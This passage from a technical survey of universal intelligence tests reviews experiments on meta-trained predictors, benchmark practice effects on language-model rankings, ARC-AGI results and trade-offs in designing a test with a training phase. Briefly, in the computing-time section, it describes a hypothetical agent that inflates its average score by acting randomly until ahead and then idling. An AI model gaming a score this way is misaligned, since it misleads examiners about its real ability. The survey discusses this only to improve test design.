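Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. An exact Bayesian player of a win-or-lose bandit only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each lever. The researchers trained a second network to translate these counts into the LSTM's internal state, and found that the LSTM's outputs from the translated state were still largely right. The similarity between the translated and actual states is weaker evidence on its own, because untrained networks often matched about as well.

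### Training on a universal machine

The closest experiment to Legg and Veness's proposal is *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), from a Google DeepMind team that included Hutter and Veness. The team trained networks to predict the output of random programs written in BrainPhoque, a variant of BF, the language used in AIQ. The programs take no actions as input, so the task is pure prediction.

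The sampler writes each program while running it. Whenever execution reaches the end of the program, the sampler draws another instruction from a set of seven, which is BF's set without the instruction that reads input. It ignores any instruction to end a loop that never began, so every program is valid. Each program can use 200 memory cells and an alphabet of 17 symbols, and it stops after running 1,000 steps or printing 256 symbols. According to the published conference version, the programs receive no random bits, so Grau-Moya and colleagues covered only deterministic sequences.

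All but about one in 5,000 programs produce very regular outputs. The researchers built a second sampler that favours useful combinations of instructions and raises the share of interesting sequences 137-fold, but they did not retrain the reported networks on its output.

They also proved that changing the sampler in this way preserves universality, provided that every program keeps a nonzero probability and a few technical conditions hold. Their proof constructs another universal machine on which ordinary random programs produce the same distribution of outputs as the changed sampler does on the original machine. Choosing a better sampler is therefore equivalent to choosing a different reference machine.

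The experiment compared five architectures: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, and Transformers. Each came in three sizes, from 898 weights in the smallest recurrent network to 4.7 million in the largest Transformer. Every network trained for 500,000 rounds on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total.

The main measure was cumulative regret, which is the extra log loss over a whole sequence compared with a predictor that knows the source. Besides universal-machine output, the researchers trained and tested the same architectures on two simpler kinds of data:

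| Training and test data | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones | Exact Bayesian predictor | The largest Transformer and LSTM match it or come close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | Correct answers | Larger networks do better, and the largest Transformer is clearly best |
| Output of random BrainPhoque programs | Upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor | Larger networks generally do better, and all of them beat the limit |

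Context tree weighting, the exact predictor in the first row, sets a known upper limit on performance. The trained network matches it, which is the best evidence that a network can learn to implement a large Bayesian mixture.

No such ceiling can be calculated for the universal machine, because Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. The researchers instead calculated an upper limit on the predictor's loss. They took the program behind each sequence, removed instructions that obviously had no effect, and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each one left, so a program with 20 remaining instructions gives a limit of 56 bits. The predictor's actual loss may be much lower, because many other programs can print the same sequence. The networks lost less than this limit without seeing the programs, so they had learned a lot about what the machine tends to print. How close they came to the best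 possible predictor is unknown.

The first two rows also support Legg and Veness's claim on a small scale. The large Transformer architecture did best or nearly best on two very different distributions when trained separately on each. However, neither distribution is universal, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment on a second universal machine.

### Network size and the number of samples

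Larger networks usually did better on all three kinds of data, so the benefit of training depends on the learner's capacity. But extra capacity helps only if the network learns to use it. Networks with an added tape were among the worst on the first kind of data, probably because they never learned to use the tape.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the number of samples, because every network trained on the same amount of data. For a network trained on finitely many sequences, Li and Teng's theory bounds the average extra prediction error by three terms, which reflect what the network cannot represent, imperfect optimisation, and the limited sample. Only the last term shrinks as the number of sequences grows, and it shrinks exponentially. A small network can therefore stop improving well short of the ceiling, like the copier in the two-button game, however many samples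 it trains on.

The type of sample matters too. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two Transformers together on a language similar to BF. One network, the generator, writes programs, and the other, the learner, predicts their output. The generator earns more reward for programs that extend what the learner has recently been learning. Very easy programs and random noise earn little reward.

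The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and other natural data. They did not train its weights on any of these, though they used some text and DNA to choose training settings. The learner's loss fell predictably as they used more computing power. When they replaced the generator with a fixed sampler that favours short programs, performance improved much more slowly. Random samples from a universal machine include every kind of structure in principle, but a network that already predicts the simple ones learns little from most of them.

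In the training phase of a universal test, an agent can learn the test's own task frequencies from raw samples, but training on them may be an inefficient way to produce a capable learner. A curriculum like this one can produce a better learner but changes those frequencies, so an examiner could use the curriculum first and raw samples afterwards.

### Better learners or better-matched ones

A trained network could do well on the test because it has become a better learner in general, or because training has biased it towards the kinds of task in the test. For a Bayesian predictor, these explanations are hard to separate using the test alone, since a prior that favours the right tasks also makes learning them faster. Testing on tasks from other sources makes them easier to distinguish.

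Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks trained on BrainPhoque programs on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the simpler sequences. On the algorithmic tasks, the transfer increased accuracy only slightly, though the researchers describe it as successful. The Transformers had trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and when the test sequences ran to 1,024, their predictions deteriorated soon after the 256th symbol, often to an error ten times that of the other architectures. LSTMs performed best on these longer sequences. A network that had learned a general method of prediction would depend less on the length of its training sequences.

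*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) found more transfer with a different source of data. The method feeds random characters through an LSTM with random weights, then feeds some of the results through further random LSTMs. Each pass can add structure. Bloem proves that enough passes can imitate a universal machine running for any fixed number of steps, although the practical version does not achieve this. A Transformer then trains on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long.

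Without further training, Bloem's networks predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code substantially better than a simple statistical model that used up to five previous characters. Larger networks did better still. But on most of the artificial tasks, the networks failed to beat the simple model. In one of these tasks, each block consists of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. A perfect predictor would need an average of 0.5 bits per character, because the first half of each block determines the second. The networks did not solve this task.

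This failure matters because the reversal task has a short program in any ordinary programming language, so a predictor close to Solomonoff's, with such a language as its reference machine, would learn the task quickly. Bloem's networks had picked up regularities common in natural data, such as the tendency of frequent characters to stay frequent, but had not become universal predictors.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*. They trained small Transformers on raw bytes of text, images and audio, in every combination. They found that one small network could handle several types of data well if it had trained on them, but generally transferred poorly to types it had not seen.

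Both explanations are partly right. Training produces some general skill, and more of it in larger networks with better practice data, but the clearest and most reliable gains come on the distribution that supplied the training data. A universal test with a training phase draws its training and test environments from the same distribution, so both kinds of gain would raise an agent's score, and the test would not distinguish between them.

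### Changing the sampling machine

Neither Grau-Moya and colleagues nor Bloem trained a network on one universal machine and tested it on another. Bloem came closest by replacing the random LSTMs that generated the training data with Grau-Moya's universal machine, with limits on program length, memory and running time up to 250 times as high. The LSTM data worked better. Bloem suggests this is because graphics processors run LSTMs faster, which allows more computation per sample, and because random LSTMs may suit natural language better. The choice of sampling machine therefore affects what a network can do after a realistic amount of training.

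Li and Teng's results show what could happen when the machine changes after training. Let η be the network's extra average log loss compared with the ideal predictor for the training machine. A network with a small η can still make large errors on rare sequences. Suppose that a certain opening occurs in one training sequence in a thousand, and that the network guesses the next 100 bits blindly whenever it does. This raises the average loss by at most 100/1,000, or 0.1 bits. But in an environment that always produces this opening, the network makes 100 blind guesses every time.

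The extra squared error in a single environment of weight w can be as large as about η/w, but its average over environments, using the training weights, is only on the order of η. A score such as Υ uses this kind of average, so a network trained on the test's own machine could score well while failing badly in some rare environments.

Switching to a new machine changes the environments' weights. If no environment gets more than C times its old weight, Li and Teng bound the extra average error by a multiple of log₂ C + Cη. By the invariance theorem, C is about 2^c when a c-bit program lets the old machine simulate the new one. The ideal predictor's bound includes only the first term, which is about c, but the network's also includes Cη, which grows exponentially with c. The table gives both terms for a network with η = 0.001 bits.

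| Bits of mismatch, c | First term, c | Second term, 2^c · η |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 20 | about 1,050 |
| 30 | 30 | about 1.1 million |

The total squared error on this measure can never exceed 512 for a sequence of 256 symbols, so at 20 bits the bound no longer guarantees anything. An actual network may do far better than these upper limits, but Li and Teng prove that no better general guarantee is possible for single environments. On Hibbard's rigged machine, a rare failure could determine almost the entire test score.

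A network with frozen weights lacks the ideal predictor's protection against a mismatched prior, because errors in rare environments added too little to its training loss to be corrected. It needs new training on the new machine, as Legg and Veness proposed. Pre-training can make this faster. When Bloem further trained a pre-trained network on Wikipedia or Linux code, it reached roughly the same final performance as a network without pre-training, but about a million sequences sooner, not counting the 20 million artificial sequences used in pre-training.

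Training on many machines might also prepare a network for an unfamiliar one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal learner for such data as one that keeps a prior over possible universal machines and updates it on evidence. Like Solomonoff's predictor, this learner is incomputable. Ordinary meta-training on a single machine does not train a network to allow for frequencies that differ from that machine's. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that meta-trained agents act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities, and proposes training methods that make them respond differently when they lack that knowledge.

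### Planning with a learned predictor

There is much less evidence about learning to act than about learning to predict. Grau-Moya's and Bloem's networks only predict, and their outputs don't affect their later inputs. Mikulik's bandit agents learned to act almost optimally, including when to try the less familiar lever, but their tasks had only two levers and 20 steps.

An agent could instead use a trained predictor to plan, as AIXI does with its mixture. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows why good predictions may not be enough. Log loss measures predictions only for the actions taken in training. If the training data for the two-button game includes only presses of "left", a network can predict every result perfectly and still make arbitrary predictions about "right". A planner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to choose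 actions that the network wrongly rates as good. Actions that the network wrongly rates as bad go untried, as under the dogmatic prior.

Suwandi bounds the resulting error in a policy's predicted value. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

δ + √(ln 2 · c · η / 2)

Here c (not the simulator length above) is a limit on how much more often the policy reaches a situation than the training behaviour did, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a part of the environment where it exceeds that limit. If δ is 0, c is 10 and η is 0.01 bits, the predicted value can be wrong by up to 0.19, which is enough to reverse many choices. With the same δ and c, reducing the maximum error to about 0.02 requires an η of 0.0001 bits. If the policy always goes somewhere that training never did, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, however small η is.

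Rare environments make the problem worse. Suwandi proves that prediction errors can grow with the rarity of the environment multiplied by the rarity of the actions, although the two don't always combine. If an environment comes up once in a thousand training episodes, and the agent independently tries an action once in a hundred, the two occur together only once in 100,000 episodes. An examiner who wants training to improve both action and prediction therefore has to consider which actions the agent tries during training, as well as how many environments it sees.

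## Evidence from language-model benchmarks

The networks in those experiments started untrained, and the researchers chose all their inputs. Language models differ widely in their preparation for a test, and some of that preparation is aimed at the test itself. A language-model benchmark is a set of questions or puzzles with a scoring rule. People choose the tasks, so a benchmark is not a universal measure, and it has no reference machine. But benchmarks show how scores and rankings change when some systems are more familiar with the type of task than others, and when an examiner gives them all the same practice.

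### Seeing the answers and practising the task

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may simply remember them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this from "training on the test task", their term for any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training. For example, a model trained on multiple-choice questions from other exams has trained on the task of a multiple-choice benchmark, even if it has seen none of that benchmark's questions.

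Developers openly prepare their models for benchmarks. Some mix question-and-answer templates into the pretraining text, and others choose the mixture of text by checking which one raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It is close to what Legg and Veness proposed, except that each developer decides privately how much practice its model gets.

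Checks for contamination don't detect this kind of practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check can find copied or paraphrased questions, but a model that passes may still have had far more practice than competing models.

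The line between contamination and legitimate learning is less clear in a universal test. Many AIQ programs are very short, so an agent that trains on random samples will see some of them again in the test. That would be contamination on a benchmark of unique puzzles, but short programs are supposed to come up often in a universal test, and an agent that remembers them has learned something true about the distribution.

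### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Base models are trained to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems.

The researchers divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, because developers' reports began to mention task-related training around then. They then fitted the formula

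score = r + α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θ · N

Here C is the computation used in the model's original training, r is the score from random guessing, and c_e is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ (theta) is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned all the models by further adjusting their weights on examples of the task. Each model was trained on the same data three times, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. The older models, many of which had previously scored about as well as random guessing, gained much more than the newer ones.

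This result alone doesn't prove that the newer models had practised, because fine-tuning might have offset some other advantage of theirs, such as better training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the gap using only older models, by fine-tuning a copy of each on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. Further fine-tuning of both groups then removed the difference, so an examiner can remove the advantage of earlier practice without knowing which models had it.

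Another experiment changed the format of the questions. HellaSwag tests common sense, and the ARC Challenge is a set of school questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below. Both are normally scored by checking which answer the model considers the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, newer models scored much higher, but fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions removed the gap. The gap on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options.

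The gap between newer and older models appears or disappears depending on the format of the same questions, so memorised answers are a poor explanation for it. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily more knowledgeable. Like the conventions of a reference machine, the multiple-choice format has little to do with the ability the examiner wants to measure, but a system unfamiliar with it can look incompetent.

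The shared practice also changed the rankings. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and at most 21 and 16 places respectively. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and no Pythia model scored better than chance. After fine-tuning, the three families improved with computation at nearly the same rate, and none was better than expected for its computation.

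Practice can reveal abilities that a model's score without practice may not show. Without it, older models beat guessing on MMLU only once their original training reached about 10²² computing operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After training on 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a model with 410 million weights, so the smaller models had evidently been able to learn the task.

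The method needs a lot of practice data, which may be expensive or unavailable. It can also fail if a developer has trained on private data better than any the examiner can offer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that models can be compared fairly only after substantial fine-tuning, so a few samples would probably leave much of the head start in place.

### Agreement between rankings

If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this using 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion weights. The benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, general question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

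For each of the 1,464 pairs of model and benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples, going through them five times. They tried three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the weights, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and scored it on the test questions. This method is closer to Legg and Veness's proposal than the earlier study's was, because the practice examples come from the same benchmark as the test.

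Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks with a τ of 0.52 rank roughly 440 of those pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 220 at a τ of 0.76. Fine-tuning therefore removed about half of the disagreements.

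After fine-tuning, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, where models must give short factual answers, had an average τ of 0.23 with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning and 0.74 after it. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had created this agreement by giving the models something new in common. They measured how well each model, before any fine-tuning, predicted texts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among base models, the ranking by prediction agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed differences that already existed. The average τ was only 0.51 for models that had already learned to follow instructions, because that earlier training changes how well they predict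 ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest single factor underlying the models' scores explained 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% after it. Within the Qwen family, its share rose from 74% to 93%. They describe this factor as a measure of "model potential", but models' scores on it also rise with the computation used in their original training. It may therefore reflect how much a model already knew as well as the efficient learning that a universal test with a training phase is meant to reward.

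The choice of benchmarks probably makes training look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve. Excluding them is reasonable when many other benchmarks are available, but a universal test must keep every environment in its distribution, including those where practice doesn't help, such as the AIQ programs that give random rewards.

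Fine-tuning is also often impossible, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models and many recent benchmarks have no training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the training set with reinforcement learning at test time. This brings rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark into line about as well as ordinary fine-tuning does. Practising at test time might teach a model the particular test instead of the type of task, so the researchers also checked their results on held-out questions.

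### Puzzles with examples but no answers

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to limit how much practice can raise a score. François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, introduced the first one in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmarks, publishes practice puzzles and keeps the official test puzzles private. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can learn the conventions and common ideas from earlier puzzles but not the answer to a new one.

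A solver can also practise during the test. In test-time training, it adjusts its weights on the example pairs of the puzzles it is about to solve, without seeing the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes this method as the breakthrough of the 2024 contest, where it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in 2020, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored about 20%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, introduced in 2025, that year's winning team from NVIDIA scored 24% with a model of 4 billion weights that used both test-time training and artificially generated puzzles.

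These scores come from different systems in different years, so they don't isolate the effect of practising during the test. Small networks that start with random weights offer clearer evidence. One of these, CompressARC, trains on a single puzzle at a time and uses no outside data. It looks for a short description of the puzzle, much as the universal prior favours short programs. It solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

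Practice on many puzzles helps further. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small Transformer that trains from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, using the published training puzzles and the examples of the evaluation puzzles. It solves 44% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Large language models may have had far more practice. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could produce such a wide range of puzzles that few of the private ones would be unfamiliar to the model. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 model on one puzzle. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither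 ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model correctly translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data, but it does not show how much the data affected its score.

ARC-AGI-2 is now close to solved. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined another model's answers scored 54%. On December 4, 2026, the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The contest systems run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest commercial models.

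### Learning inside unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games and comes closer to the setting of universal intelligence. At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one of a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones.

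The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit. Actions spent exploring count as much as actions spent winning, so slow learning lowers the score, as it does in Υ. Thinking before a move does not count as an action.

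ARC-AGI-3's rules allow learning within a game but are intended to exclude special preparation for the benchmark. The Foundation never officially reports scores on the 25 public games, because a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100% on them. Another 110 games are private, and the designers deliberately made them harder than the public ones and different in kind. The official leaderboard is meant for general-purpose models whose developers haven't trained them on similar games or added software written for the benchmark. The Foundation can only enforce this "to the extent possible", since it cannot inspect a company's training data.

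An early test shows why the Foundation distrusts preparation by designers. Researchers who had seen three of the public games wrote software to help a model play. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. Like the fine tuning of agents in the AIQ experiments, the designers' knowledge helped only on games it suited.

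When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5%, and in May 2026 newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Memory was part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense the older parts of a long session. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

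The Foundation now tests models in two ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The table's scores on the private games come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) and Faisal's report of the December results.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
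|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The gap between the columns is due entirely or almost entirely to memory, because the model's weights are the same in both. The choice between a reset and carry-over arises within an environment as well as between environments. An agent's policy depends on its whole history, so a test setup that discards part of the agent's reasoning after every move scores a different agent with less memory.

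Learning in memory was also enough for high scores in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, which allows systems built for the benchmark. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that use short series of moves to test guesses about a game. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, and never adjust any weights on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results.

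Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise from 0.5% to 81.2% on the official leaderboard comes from better general learning. The Standard harness differs from the setup at launch, and developers have had nine months to train on similar games. Training on copies of the public games would probably not have been enough to produce this rise, since the private games were built to differ from them.

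### From benchmarks to universal measures

Legg and Veness's claim concerns agents that differ in their built-in expectations but receive the same training. Language models have already received enormous amounts of unequal training, and their developers seldom disclose what it contained. Giving each model the same extra practice doesn't make their total training equal, and it removes a head start only if it continues until more practice would hardly help any of them. Models seem to have reached that point on multiple-choice questions, but they may not reach it on tasks that take longer to learn.

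The same problem affects comparisons between learning methods. If one model learns a new task faster than another, it may have a better architecture, or its earlier training may have included something similar. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training each architecture from scratch on the same data, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did with their small networks. That would be far too expensive for the largest models.

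The 24 benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues are a little like 24 reference machines, since each favours different tasks. The rise in agreement from 0.52 to 0.76 is the best available evidence that practice makes rankings less dependent on the examiner's choice of tasks. But people wrote all of these benchmarks for language models, most are multiple-choice tests, and every model had read large amounts of relevant text before the tests. Two universal machines can differ much more than these benchmarks do. The evidence fits Legg and Veness's milder expectation about ordinary agents on fairly natural machines, but it has no bearing on machines as strange as Hibbard's.

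Agreement between rankings is also a weaker result than Legg and Veness predicted. They predicted that powerful agents would score highly everywhere, but two benchmarks can rank models in the same order even if every model does badly on one of them.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from question answering, where a model's choices don't affect the inputs it receives next. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, but it has no training phase, and its public games are not drawn from the same distribution as its private ones. A more relevant experiment would let agents practise on games drawn at random from the same source as the test games, and compare their scores and rankings before and after practice.

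## Choices in designing a test with a training phase

The table lists the main decisions an examiner has to make before running a test with a training phase. Each decision changes what the score means, and every option has a drawback.

| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between environments | Reset: leaves out practice, but still rewards designers who guessed the machine | Carry-over: includes knowledge of the test's conventions |
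| Number of training episodes | Few: favours fast learners, and luck matters more | Many: comes close to the agent's final level, but slow learners catch up and costs rise |
| Length of episodes | Short: covers more programs, but the agent may not work any of them out | Long: makes complex programs learnable, but fewer fit the budget |
| Control of training | Examiner: gives every agent the same practice, whether or not it suits them | Agent: includes skill at organising practice |
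| Rewards during training | Count them: punishes exploration | Ignore them: lets recklessness go unpunished |
| Computation | No limit: lets slow brute-force search score well | Limit: mixes ability with speed |
| Reference machine | Publish it: outsiders can check it, but designers can prepare for it | Keep it secret: designers can't prepare, but outsiders can't check |
| Repeated programs | Keep them: preserves the distribution, but rewards memory | Remove them: excludes rote memory, but changes the distribution |

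### Dividing the training budget

A million training steps could be split into 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps or ten episodes of 100,000. With 1,000 episodes, an agent can learn roughly how often each common kind of program appears. With ten, it has a 60% chance of never encountering a kind that makes up 5% of the test. But short episodes may end before the agent has understood the program it is in, in which case it learns little about what the harder programs have in common.

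The right length depends on the environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, expect 1,000 interactions to be enough in an environment with a complexity of 5. They warn that in a very complex environment, a very intelligent agent might still score no better than a random one after 1,000 interactions. Hibbard adds that if every environment weights time the same way, even the best agents' rewards approach zero as complexity increases, and suggests different weights for different environments. An examiner could follow this advice by giving longer programs longer episodes, but that would use much of the budget on rare programs and add another arbitrary rule to a test that already depends on an arbitrary machine.

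### Free practice

*Universal Intelligence* describes two agents that show why it matters whether training rewards count. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36, and the explorer doesn't catch up until cycle 640. If the examiner treats the first 80 cycles as training and ignores their rewards, the explorer is ahead as soon as scoring starts.

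*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes ignoring practice rewards and letting the agent decide how long to practise. Each agent gets a fixed amount of time in a game and chooses when to switch from learning to evaluation, after which it can't switch back. The game restarts at the switch, because otherwise an agent could wait until it was about to win, switch, and then stop playing. An agent's score is its average reward over the episodes it completes after switching, or zero if it never switches. This design lets an agent that reasons its way to a solution skip practice, and lets one that evolves its strategy by trial and error practise for nearly all of its time.

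Their learning phase takes place inside a single game, but an examiner could apply the same rule to a whole test. But the agent has to understand the rule. Otherwise, a reward-maximiser such as AIXI will keep collecting practice rewards and may never switch. If the examiner fixes the length of training instead, agents don't need to understand the rule, but an agent that finishes learning early gains nothing from the remaining time. Ignoring practice rewards also hides how much damage an agent does while it learns, which matters if the examiner wants to know how it would behave outside a simulation.

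The examiner can also supply some of the experience through demonstrations, a sequence of lessons or forced actions, which can overcome a dogmatic prior. The score then depends partly on the teacher. If one agent does better after good lessons and another after random samples, an examiner who offers only one kind of training favours one of them.

### Limits on computing time

Υ doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the person. In a real test, though, an agent with unlimited time may never make its first move. Limiting only the number of training episodes also doesn't give agents equal training, because an agent with unlimited computation between episodes can replay each one millions of times.

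Schaul and colleagues prefer a fixed time budget to a score that rewards speed directly. Under some speed-based scores, an agent can score well by acting at random very fast, because its tiny average reward is multiplied by an enormous number of actions. They would measure time in a unit that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as processor instructions. To weight the environments, they add the logarithm of each program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds one bit and halves the environment's weight.

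Averaging the rewards stops the hyperactive agent, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that it allows a different trick. If a random action earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, an agent can act at random until its total is positive and then do nothing. Half the time it succeeds on its first action, with an average of 1. If it first gets ahead on its third action, its average is 1/3, and so on. With enough time, its expected average is about 0.57, although it has learned nothing. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer of an agent's actions the longer it sits idle. If an agent makes 40 moves in the first 10 seconds of a 100-second episode and then stops, only the first four moves count.

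### Whether to publish the reference machine

Legg and Veness published the AIQ code, so anyone can check that the machine isn't rigged as Hibbard's is. But anyone can also use the code to generate training programs. A developer could train an agent on ten million of them before the official training phase of 1,000, and the examiner's choice of 1,000 would then make very little difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet advises against any benchmark for which developers can generate unlimited new data, because they can get a high score through practice instead of building a system that generalises. This objection clearly applies to a universal test with a public machine.

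If the examiner keeps the machine secret, the agent can get samples only from the official training phase, but nobody else can check the machine or repeat the test. The examiner could prove that the machine didn't change during the test by publishing a cryptographic hash of it beforehand and the machine itself afterwards. This would not prove that the examiner chose the machine fairly. Each test would also need a new machine, because the old one would be public, so scores from different years would not be comparable.

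The test could also draw the machine at random from a public family, so that agent designers could prepare for the family but not for the particular machine. This doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because drawing a machine and then a program is equivalent to sampling from one universal prior. But it does reward agents that can learn an unfamiliar machine from samples, which is what Legg and Veness's claim is about.

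### Programs that appear in both training and test

If a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), the chance that it has appeared at least once in m training samples is

1 − (1 − 2^(−ℓ))^m

| Program length | Seen after 1,000 samples | Seen after 100,000 samples | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98% | almost 100% | about 177 |
| 12 bits | 22% | almost 100% | about 2,800 |
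| 20 bits | 0.1% | 9% | about 727,000 |

The agent will have met nearly all the shortest programs before scoring starts and almost none of the long ones. The share of test draws that repeat programs from training depends on how many programs there are of each length. For example, suppose a machine has 64 programs of 8 bits, 1,024 of 12 bits and 524,288 of 20 bits. These groups make up 25%, 25% and 50% of the draws. After 1,000 training samples, about 30% of the test draws are programs the agent has already met.

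An examiner can discard those draws and replace them with new ones, but the result is then no longer an estimate of Υ on that machine, because simple programs lose nearly all their weight. The 8-bit programs fall from 25% of the scored episodes to 0.7%, while the 20-bit programs rise from 50% to 71%.

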